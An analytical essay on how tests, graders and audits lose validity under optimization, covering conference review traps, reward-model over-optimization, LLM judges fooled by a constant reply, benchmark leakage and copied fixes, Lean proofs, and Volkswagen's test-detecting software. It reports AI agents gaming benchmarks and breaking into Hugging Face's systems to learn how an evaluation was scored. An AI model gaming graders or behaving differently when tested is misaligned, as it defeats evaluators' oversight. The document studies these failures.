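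ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Its organizers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, which reviews both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. The area chairs considered this when judging a review's quality.

In papers, ICLR concentrated on references to publications that don't exist. Its software checked each reference against databases and a web search, but it also flagged genuine ones, such as those whose foreign titles had been translated into English. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper, and authors could appeal a rejection. An invented reference is better grounds for punishment than a suspicious writing style, because it is a fault whether a person or an AI wrote it.

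### How ICML caught reviewers

ICML's organizers used hidden text themselves in 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that some reviewers worked under a policy that prohibited LLMs, while others could use them to understand papers and polish reviews. Everyone under the strict policy had chosen it or said they would accept either one.

The organizers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases. For each paper, they drew two at random and hid an instruction in the file telling any LLM to include both in its review. They found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs had used them in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total.

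Most of the 506 reviewers were serving under reciprocal reviewing, which requires each submitted paper to have an author who reviews other papers. ICML rejected 497 papers (about 2% of all submissions) submitted by 398 of these reviewers. It also deleted the 795 reviews and dismissed 51 reviewers who had used LLMs for more than half of their reviews.

Because the organizers drew the phrases at random, a reviewer's writing style was very unlikely to cause a false accusation. If a person's review happened to contain ten phrases from the dictionary, it would contain 45 of the more than 14 billion possible pairs, so the chance of matching the pair for that paper would be about 3 in a billion. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews written under the strict policy. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed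 the hidden text and was only commenting on it.

The accusations were almost certainly right, but the penalty also hurt people nobody had accused. When a paper was rejected because of one author's review of someone else's work, its other authors lost their place too.

The method also misses many violations. Reviewers can remove the hidden text or edit the review, and the trap was publicly known for almost the whole review period. The 1% is therefore a minimum, and it doesn't show that ICML had fewer AI-written reviews than ICLR.

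NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, set a similar trap later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that reviewer Sören Auer saw the hidden text after converting a file to another format. He blamed the authors and initially rejected their paper, then changed his mind when he found similar text in a second one. NeurIPS says it tells reviewers who notice the text not to penalize the paper, but that won't help an author whose reviewer never mentions the text.

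Auer objects that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, says researchers there strongly supported it.

It is also unclear whether ICML's guarantee against false accusations applies at NeurIPS. The guarantee depends on drawing rare combinations of phrases separately for each paper. At NeurIPS, the telltale phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write, and one reviewer found the same hidden instruction in all four papers she was reviewing. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details, saying this would make the trap less effective.

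### How far to trust AI-text detectors

A publisher can't plant phrases in advance to find out whether an author used AI, so it has to rely on detectors that judge the finished text. Early detectors were often unfair to people writing in a second language. In a 2023 test by Stanford researchers, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English-exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-written.

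The best detectors have improved a lot. Emi reports that Pangram's detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human documents overall and 1 in 100,000 scientific papers from arXiv. These are the company's own figures, but a 2025 test by University of Chicago economists also found very few false positives for Pangram. An open-source detector in the same test wrongly flagged a large share of human writing, so one product's accuracy is a poor guide to another's. ICLR's organizers ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and still called the accuracy of such systems "far from perfect".

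Even a small false-positive rate matters when the penalty is severe. About 60,000 of ICLR's reviews were not fully AI-generated, by Pangram's count. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag 6 of them, and one with a rate of 1% would flag 600. Even 600 mistakes may be tolerable if a flag only prompts an area chair to reread the review, but 6 could waste years of work if a flag leads to the rejection of the reviewer's own paper. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, uses detection software on grant applications, and penalties for breaking its AI rules can include ending a grant, according to CITI Program.

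The mistakes may also fall on the same people repeatedly. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), the study behind ICML's method, points out that a low average error rate doesn't protect someone who naturally writes like an LLM. Using two detectors may not help that person. If each wrongly flags 1% of honest reviews and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag only 1 in 10,000 honest reviews. But if both react to the same formal style, the rate could stay close to 1%. The paper also warns that people's writing changes as they read and use LLM text, so a control based on old reviews may make a detector look safer than it is.

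Detection can also discourage legitimate uses of AI. Schneier and Sanders welcome AI assistance for people who write in a second language or can't afford an editor, ECOticias reports. Better-funded researchers could already pay for such help. A rule against AI-written text would take that help away from those who need it most.

arXiv punishes carelessness instead. Since May 2026, authors who post unchecked LLM output have risked a one-year suspension, but only on "incontrovertible evidence", according to CERN Courier (2026). Examples include invented references and notes the LLM left for the author. This standard protects honest authors, though anyone who proofreads an AI-written paper can avoid suspension.

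### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

A limit on the number of papers doesn't require anyone to work out who wrote them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. It also received almost 9,000 support requests in that last month.

Submissions to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in two years, but the blogger paulgp found that the number of machine-learning papers grew by 18% a year both before and after 2024.

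arXiv doesn't peer-review papers, but volunteer moderators check them before they appear. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were sending in many low-quality papers, which could delay everyone else's by days or weeks. Moderators also saw more "salami papers", which spread one study over several articles.

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has not allowed anyone to submit more than two papers per calendar month or have more than three active submissions at once. Rejected papers count toward the monthly limit. Boboris calls the new limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

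Submissions still rose by 4.4% between September and October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But the cap might have prevented nearly 5,000 more, because October is usually a busy month. In 2024, submissions rose by about a sixth between September and October, to around 24,000, and a similar rise in 2026 would have brought about 47,000. Without allowing for the usual October rise, the cap seems to have had no effect, since a total that doubles in two years grows by about 3% a month, which would have meant about 41,500 papers.

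One month of data can't show which comparison is better. Some authors may have held papers back until November, and others may still have been finding ways around the limit. The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. The total is also an indirect measure of success, because arXiv wanted to save moderators' time. The hours moderators work and the delays authors face would be more informative.

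Avasthi (2026) objects that the submission cap ties the pace of science to the time volunteers have. With AI tools and automated laboratories, some researchers can go from a question to a result in days, but they now have to wait to share it. The objection seems strongest where a computer has already checked a proof, since moderators then have less to assess.

ICML has tried a more targeted rule that treats an author's other submissions to the conference as prior work, so an author's papers on related topics must cite and discuss each other. This makes it harder to pass off parts of one study as separate contributions, without restricting someone who has several different results.

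### The NIH limit on grant applications

The NIH introduced a stricter limit a year before arXiv. Starting with its September 25, 2025 deadline, it accepts at most six applications per principal investigator (the researcher who leads a project) each calendar year, with a few exceptions, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions*. The NIH's notice in the Federal Register (2025) says that relatively few applications came from people who averaged more than six a year. But AI tools had allowed some investigators to submit more than 40. The limit cuts those investigators' applications by at least 85% and doesn't affect most others.

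The NIH limit is also harder to evade by taking turns as the lead applicant. It covers projects with several principal investigators too, so a team that wants to exceed it has to put someone else in charge. Few researchers would give up control of a grant just to submit another application.

arXiv could count every paper against all its authors, but that would create a different problem. Cao (2025), in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections*, examines limits of this kind at AI conferences such as CVPR 2025. If a conference rejects a paper because one author has submitted too many, the co-authors lose it too. A professor with 30 papers barely notices, but a student may have had only that one.

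### Fees, endorsements and reciprocal reviewing

A submission fee would let productive researchers send as many papers as they liked. Suppose publication is worth $1,000 to an author, and a journal accepts 80% of good papers and 20% of weak ones, as in the first row of the table. Submitting a good paper is then worth $800 on average and submitting a weak one $200, so a $300 fee deters only weak submissions. But it would also deter students and researchers in poor countries who can't afford $300, however good their work is. A business that sells authorship of fake papers could pass the fee on to its customers.

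Since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to find an established author to endorse them. Previously, an academic email address was enough. Endorsement is free for authors, but it favors people with connections and, like TrustRank, puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Established authors can also endorse carelessly or sell endorsements. arXiv could discourage this by holding endorsers responsible for what their newcomers submit, but cautious researchers might then refuse to endorse strangers.

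Reciprocal reviewing is the only one of these measures that adds reviewers. If each paper supplies someone who writes as many reviews as the paper needs, doubling the number of papers also doubles the number of reviews. But some of these reviewers will be inexperienced or unwilling, and an LLM lets them meet the requirement with almost no effort. A conference can threaten to reject their papers, as ICML did, though this would also penalize their co-authors. The requirement is also harder on a researcher working alone, who has to write all the reviews, than on a team of ten, which could give them to whichever member has time.

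## Tests and graders for AI systems: scores that stop measuring ability

An LLM produces far more answers during training and testing than people could grade, so its developers use software for most of the grading.

Developers use three main kinds of automated grader. A fixed test compares an answer with a known one, or runs a program the model has written to see if it works. An LLM judge reads an answer and scores it, or picks the better of two. A reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and predicts how much people would like a new one. Developers use reward models mainly in training, when they adjust a model so that its answers score higher.

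The AI system being tested is itself software, and training can adjust it thousands of times in whatever direction raises its score. Training can exploit a grader's weakness without anyone noticing it or intending to cheat, whereas spammers had to notice which innocent words fooled a filter.

### Reward models and over-optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a model is optimized more and more strongly for a reward model's score. Collecting human judgments at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. They used it to choose between the answers in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those choices. They treated the smaller model's score as the proxy and the large model's score as the true reward.

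They optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the proxy selects the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods raised the true reward at first and then lowered it, while the proxy score kept rising. Researchers call the second phase over-optimization.

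The curves depend on how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and called its square root d. The true reward R follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α governs the early gains and β the losses that build up later. Both depend on the reward model and differ between methods.

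For best-of-n selection with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward is R = d − 0.25d². Its slope, 1 − 0.5d, reaches zero at d = 2, where the reward peaks at 1. In general, the peak is at d = α/(2β). The divergence for best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each value of d corresponds to a number of answers, n.

| Answers the proxy chooses from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
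| About 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million gives no gain at all. The last row is an extrapolation well beyond the experiments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then predicted their results for up to 60,000.

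Such a peak suggests that the search has reached kinds of answers that the proxy systematically overrates. Ordinary random error wouldn't produce it. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed with equal variance, half of any rise in the proxy score would be real on average, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy score but wouldn't fall.

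Larger reward models and more training data both delayed the damage. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point, a popular safeguard, did no better than stopping early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. To know when to stop, a developer needs occasional independent checks, because the proxy score doesn't show when actual performance peaks.

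These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now very old. The same rise and fall appeared in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which examined methods that train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. Researchers are still refining the formulas. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit law for how the number of human comparisons affects the outcome. Such a law would help a developer decide how many more comparisons to buy.

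### LLM judges

The 2024 study measured "true" quality by having an LLM, GPT-4, judge which answers were better. Several popular leaderboards worked the same way at the time. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested them with a "null model" that gave the same reply to every question. It achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, enough to rank at the top.

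The reply was useless to anyone asking a question, but its wording misled the judge, much like the instructions some applicants hide in résumés. The AlpacaEval figure already included a correction for length, because developers had learned that judges favored long answers, but the correction did not prevent this exploit.

In 2025, researchers at Tencent and Princeton found a similar weakness in LLM graders that were given the correct answer. Some marked replies as correct when they contained only a stock opening phrase. Retraining a grader with such replies labeled as wrong largely fixed this. Such retraining, like retraining a spam filter, protects best against known tricks.

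LLMs have become much better at finding mistakes. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well LLMs find errors in research papers that evaluate government policies. The best models caught about 30% of errors in early 2025 and about 83% by February 2026. In July 2026, one model caught 99% of errors in papers that contained a single error. The cost of catching half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

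The false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate, because a checker that objected to everything would catch every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured the validity of the objections with an earlier model than the one that reached 99%. Errors are also easier to catch in ordinary papers than in papers that someone has revised repeatedly until they pass the checker. The proxies in the 2022 experiments were fairly accurate on ordinary answers but failed on heavily optimized ones. Today's judges can probably withstand more optimization before they fail, but a high score on ordinary cases doesn't show how much more. Judges may also favor particular writing styles, as LLMs in the hiring experiments favored their own prose.

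### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Fixed tests don't depend on a judge's preferences, because a program either passes or fails. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and the report, and has to fix the problem. The grader then runs tests the model hasn't seen to check that the fix works and nothing else has broken.

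Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were impossible or unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three people on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The leading AI companies soon quoted their scores on it when they announced new models.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's older models hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and another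 5.1% had other faults.

The answers had also leaked, because the projects are public and companies train models on public code. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Training on the fix helps most on the unfair tasks, because the model can then reproduce the name of the function.

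The two faults together make high scores hard to believe. The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were flawed. By September 2026 the top score was 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page that the company no longer updates with new models. If Vals AI ran all 500 tasks, the top model failed about 15, so it must have passed at least 67 or so of the flawed ones. Newer models may be better at guessing what a project's maintainers would have done, but one can't tell from the score alone whether a model guessed well or remembered the answer.

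Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, which covers the research group's own runs of the test, now labels the test "Flawed". Epoch AI blocks internet access during the test and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. These measures stop a model from looking up an answer, but they can't remove one it learned in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Less than five months later, in July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

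Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured how much copying raised a model's score. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had found the published fix in 63% of the tasks it solved, or about 55% of all tasks. When Cursor closed off the project histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Copying therefore inflated the score by only about 14 points, apparently because the model could solve about three-quarters of the copied tasks without help. It may have looked up many answers because that was quicker.

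### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A fix can pass every test and still be poor code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review fixes that had passed the automated grader. The maintainers would have rejected many of these fixes. They came from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the share rejected could differ in the others.

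The coding company Cognition built a test around that question. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects. Each task has a list of criteria. Some are "blockers", which a solution must meet for the maintainer to accept it, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. A solution that passes all the blockers gets a weighted score that also covers qualities such as readability.

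The grader uses ordinary software wherever it can. It runs tests for correctness, counts the files and lines changed, and checks that the model's own tests fail on the original, broken code, since a test that passes on broken code isn't testing the repair. An LLM judges mainly readability and design. Another LLM adjusts some tests to fit the solution, for example when the model chose a different function name. This addresses the most common flaw in SWE-bench Verified, but it also makes the results of some seemingly mechanical tests depend partly on an LLM's judgment.

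Before a task goes into use, its author tests the grader with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and with a correct solution unlike the expected one. If the grader gets either wrong, the author revises the criteria. An AI agent also checks the task for ways to cheat. Cognition reports, from its own comparison, that the resulting test makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading tests.

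Maintainers' standards can be as hard to guess as an unmentioned function name. One task was to write a new function for printing warnings and use it throughout the project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would have seen the same output, but this was a blocker under the maintainer's criteria because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line. The objection is sensible, and in a code review the programmer could fix the problem in a minute, but on the test it means a working solution scores zero.

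Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, draws on more projects than version 1.1 and adds tasks that involve repairing security flaws and improving performance. The maintainers' own solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than in the earlier version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6%. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and from third to last of the six models compared, which suggests that Cognition did not design the new version to favor its own product.

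### Secret tests, new tests and human judgment

A held-out test is kept secret from those being tested. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private. SWE-bench was only weakly held out, because models could have learned the fixes in training even though they didn't see the tests during an attempt.

Secrecy also keeps out independent auditors. OpenAI could count the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified because anyone can read them. Outsiders can't count them in FrontierCode, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels version 1.1 "Not enough info". Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) calls for every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, including its checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Publishing hidden requirements in full would give away much of a secret test. An outside auditor could instead inspect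 the tasks in confidence and publish only the error rate.

Even a secret test becomes unreliable if developers can run it as often as they like. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a developer has 20 versions of a model that would each solve half of all such tasks. A single score will typically be off by about 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average about 59%, so publishing only that score makes the model look about 9 points better than it is. This is best-of-n selection again, with the test as the proxy. Limiting the number of attempts, or requiring developers to publish every score, would prevent it.

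A secret test also has to be kept where the model can't reach it. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. An agent that can run commands may investigate the grader as well as answer the questions, though test designers have long assumed that a model can only do the latter.

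Replacing a test's old tasks with new ones limits how long a model can benefit from a leak or a lucky fit to the old tasks. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives six leading models' scores on an old and a new version of Terminal-Bench, a test made up of tasks in a computer's command line.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
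| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |

The models' scores differed by less than 5 points on the old version, so a buyer might have concluded that they were about equally good. The scores spread over nearly 38 points on the new version, and the model that had led on the old one came fourth.

Gaming does not account for the whole drop, because the new tasks are harder and scores on any test bunch together when every model gets nearly everything right. To measure gaming separately, a designer would need new tasks as hard as the old ones. A model that did well on the old set and much worse on the matching new set would probably have learned the old test specifically. Replacing the tasks also makes scores hard to compare over time, since these figures don't show how much of last year's progress Terminal-Bench 4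 would have registered.

Human judgment can catch faults that no one thought to test for, but it takes a lot of time. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for 150 tasks. They put that work into criteria that software can apply repeatedly, which takes much less time than having a maintainer read every solution. But the criteria cover only the faults that maintainers anticipated, and a model trained against them might score well with solutions that have other faults. Having people review a small sample of solutions afresh each time would help detect this.

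Many casual human judges are easier to please than a few experts. On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for one of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. In 2025, researchers led by the AI company Cohere reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. A company that does this can publish the version voters like best. Visitors' votes also carry less information than a maintainer's decision, because visitors don't have to maintain the code afterwards.

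### Computer-checked proof

In mathematics, software can check an answer completely. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, regardless of the author's style, reputation or confidence. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that he uses Lean mainly because its library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of checked mathematics.

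Such a grader stays reliable when subjects optimize against it. If a system tries a million proofs and the kernel accepts one, that proof is as good as if it had been the first attempt. By contrast, the answer a reward model scores highest among a million may be worse than the one it scores highest among a hundred. The remaining risk is a bug that lets the kernel accept a false proof. Lean's developers published an account of one in August 2026, but such bugs are rare and people can fix them permanently.

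The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A careless translation uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the translated statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although the kernel will never accept a proof of it.

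Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous. If the translation accidentally required *a* to be less than zero, no natural number would qualify, so there could be no counterexample and the statement would be true. A proof would take a line or two, and the kernel would be right to accept it. An AI system under pressure to produce accepted proofs would benefit from this kind of mistake, so it shouldn't give the statement final approval.

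On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes this to a sign error that broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

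None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, according to Xena. If someone had tried to formalize the faulty argument, Lean's kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. This illustrates well what Lean catches, but it is weak statistical evidence that the other papers are safer. All three withdrawals came from a single error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so an error unrelated to formalization would probably have appeared in manuscripts without code anyway.

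The Lean code accompanying a paper doesn't always prove the paper's main result. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean hasn't checked the proof of the conjecture itself. OpenAI's December 2026 papers on four-dimensional spheres have a similar gap. Lean accepted one counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is enough to disprove it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also claim there are infinitely many.

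An expert can usually compare a formal statement with the original in a few minutes, but it takes much longer when the statement depends on definitions that Mathlib lacks. The AI company Axiom had its system prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who had carefully checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. That reasoning relies on mathematicians already believing the theorem. It is less reassuring for a surprising new result, which may be provable only because a definition is wrong.

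Running the checker can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Xena's author ran out of memory when he tried to check it on his own computer. He succeeded after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is broadly optimistic about AI but warns that a hurried effort to formalize everything could do lasting damage. A bad definition in a shared library can affect every theorem built on it, and the kernel won't detect the error. People therefore need to review the definitions and final statements most carefully, and can leave the proof steps to software. Programmers can divide the work the same way when they can specify exactly what a program must do. "Easy for the next maintainer to understand" has no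 precise definition yet, so FrontierCode still needs maintainers and an LLM judge.

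## Audits: when the inspected party can recognise the test

A held-out test stops its subjects from preparing answers in advance, but not from behaving well only while they are being tested, which is a bigger problem for inspectors. A pollution inspector, for example, wants to know what a factory does all year but sees it only during visits.

### The inspection game

Game theorists describe the problem with two amounts. A firm gains g from a violation that the inspector misses and loses F from one that the inspector catches. If the inspector checks a share p of all occasions, and never misses a violation during a check, each violation earns the firm

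(1 − p)g − pF

on average. Violating stops paying once p is above g/(g + F).

Suppose a factory saves $10,000 by dumping waste on a day when no inspector visits, and loses $90,000 overall if one does. Dumping is then profitable on average only if the inspector visits on fewer than 10% of days. If the inspector visits on 5% of days, each day of dumping earns the factory $5,000 on average. At 12%, it loses $2,000.

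The formula assumes that the factory can't predict the visits. If the inspector covers the same 12% of days on a published schedule, the factory can comply on those days and dump on the other 88% without risk. Recognizing the inspector at the gate works as well as having the schedule, if the factory can stop dumping in time. If it recognizes a share r of inspections, the inspection rate has to exceed

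g/(g + (1 − r)F).

| Share of inspections the factory recognizes | Rate needed with a $90,000 penalty | Rate needed with a $900,000 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 90% | 53% | 10% |
| 99% | 92% | 53% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

A larger penalty can compensate when a factory recognizes only some inspections, but it makes no difference when the factory recognizes all of them, because the inspector then never catches the factory breaking the rules.

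Inspectors also have to keep visiting when they find nothing. Suppose a visit costs the regulator $2,000, and catching a violation is worth $40,000 to it. If the factory dumps on fewer than 5% of days, the average visit costs more than it is worth. A regulator that decides each day whether to visit will then stop visiting, and dumping will become profitable again. In equilibrium, the factory dumps on 5% of days and the inspector visits on 10%. Raising the penalty then reduces the number of visits but not the amount of dumping. The regulator can avoid this by committing in advance to a fixed rate of random visits.

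### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

US regulators approved new car models with a laboratory test in which the car drives on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Starting with its 2009 models, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software could recognize this test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers, for example, the wheels spin but nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. Otherwise it weakened them, and the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

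The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on ordinary roads, with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. The researchers reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers in a California laboratory, so broken parts couldn't explain the difference.

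Volkswagen blamed the excess emissions on technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. California tested the updated cars and still found excess emissions. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels, the company admitted the deception. The EPA said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit of 0.07 grams per mile. About 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software.

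Volkswagen had meanwhile improved its detector, according to the facts it accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. Engineers suspected that the detector in some cars was misclassifying ordinary driving as a test and straining the exhaust systems. They added a check of the steering wheel's angle and installed it in cars already on the road through updates that the company presented as improvements.

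The emissions scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, but even a penalty that large doesn't deter a firm that expects never to get caught. The software in its cars recognized nearly every laboratory test, so more of those tests would have achieved little. On-road measurement worked because the software couldn't distinguish it from ordinary driving.

### On-road testing in Europe

European regulators also relied on laboratory tests, and the ICCT reported in 2014 that modern diesels emitted about seven times the European limit on the road. A car could pass without detecting the test, because the laboratory was always between 20 and 30°C and a manufacturer could weaken the emissions controls in colder weather. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that software that ran the controls fully only between 15 and 33°C was an illegal defeat device.

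Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have also had to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments. The EU extended the requirement to all new cars two years later. At first, cars could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to allow for measurement error. The allowance fell to about 1.5 times in 2020 and 1.1 times under rules that began to apply in 2023.

ADAC, a German motoring club, found in 2019 that diesels approved under the on-road test emitted about three-quarters less nitrogen oxide than earlier diesels built to the same laboratory limit. Because the limit hadn't changed, the new test probably explains much of the drop, though lawsuits and city bans on older diesels also put pressure on manufacturers.

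The on-road test sets no limit for carbon dioxide, and the gap between official and real-world emissions of it has persisted. In 2024 the European Commission published data from fuel meters in cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted about 24% more carbon dioxide than their official figures, and diesels about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted 3.5 times their official figures, mainly because drivers charged them less often than the official calculation assumed.

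### Giving auditors different answers

An auditor usually tests an algorithm by sending it a list of cases and recording its decisions. The firm that runs the algorithm often knows when this is happening, because regulators generally have to announce an audit in advance, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. The firm can then give the auditor different answers from the ones its customers get.

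*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) recounts a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators' searches therefore made the site look cleaner than it was, and Meta avoided the cost of checking all its advertisers.

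A firm may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor asks a lender about 200 men and 200 women, and accepts a gap of up to 5 percentage points between their approval rates. If the lender answered honestly, it would report approving 60% of the men and 50% of the women. By changing 10 of its 400 answers from no to yes, two for each percentage point it needs to hide, it reports 55% for women and passes.

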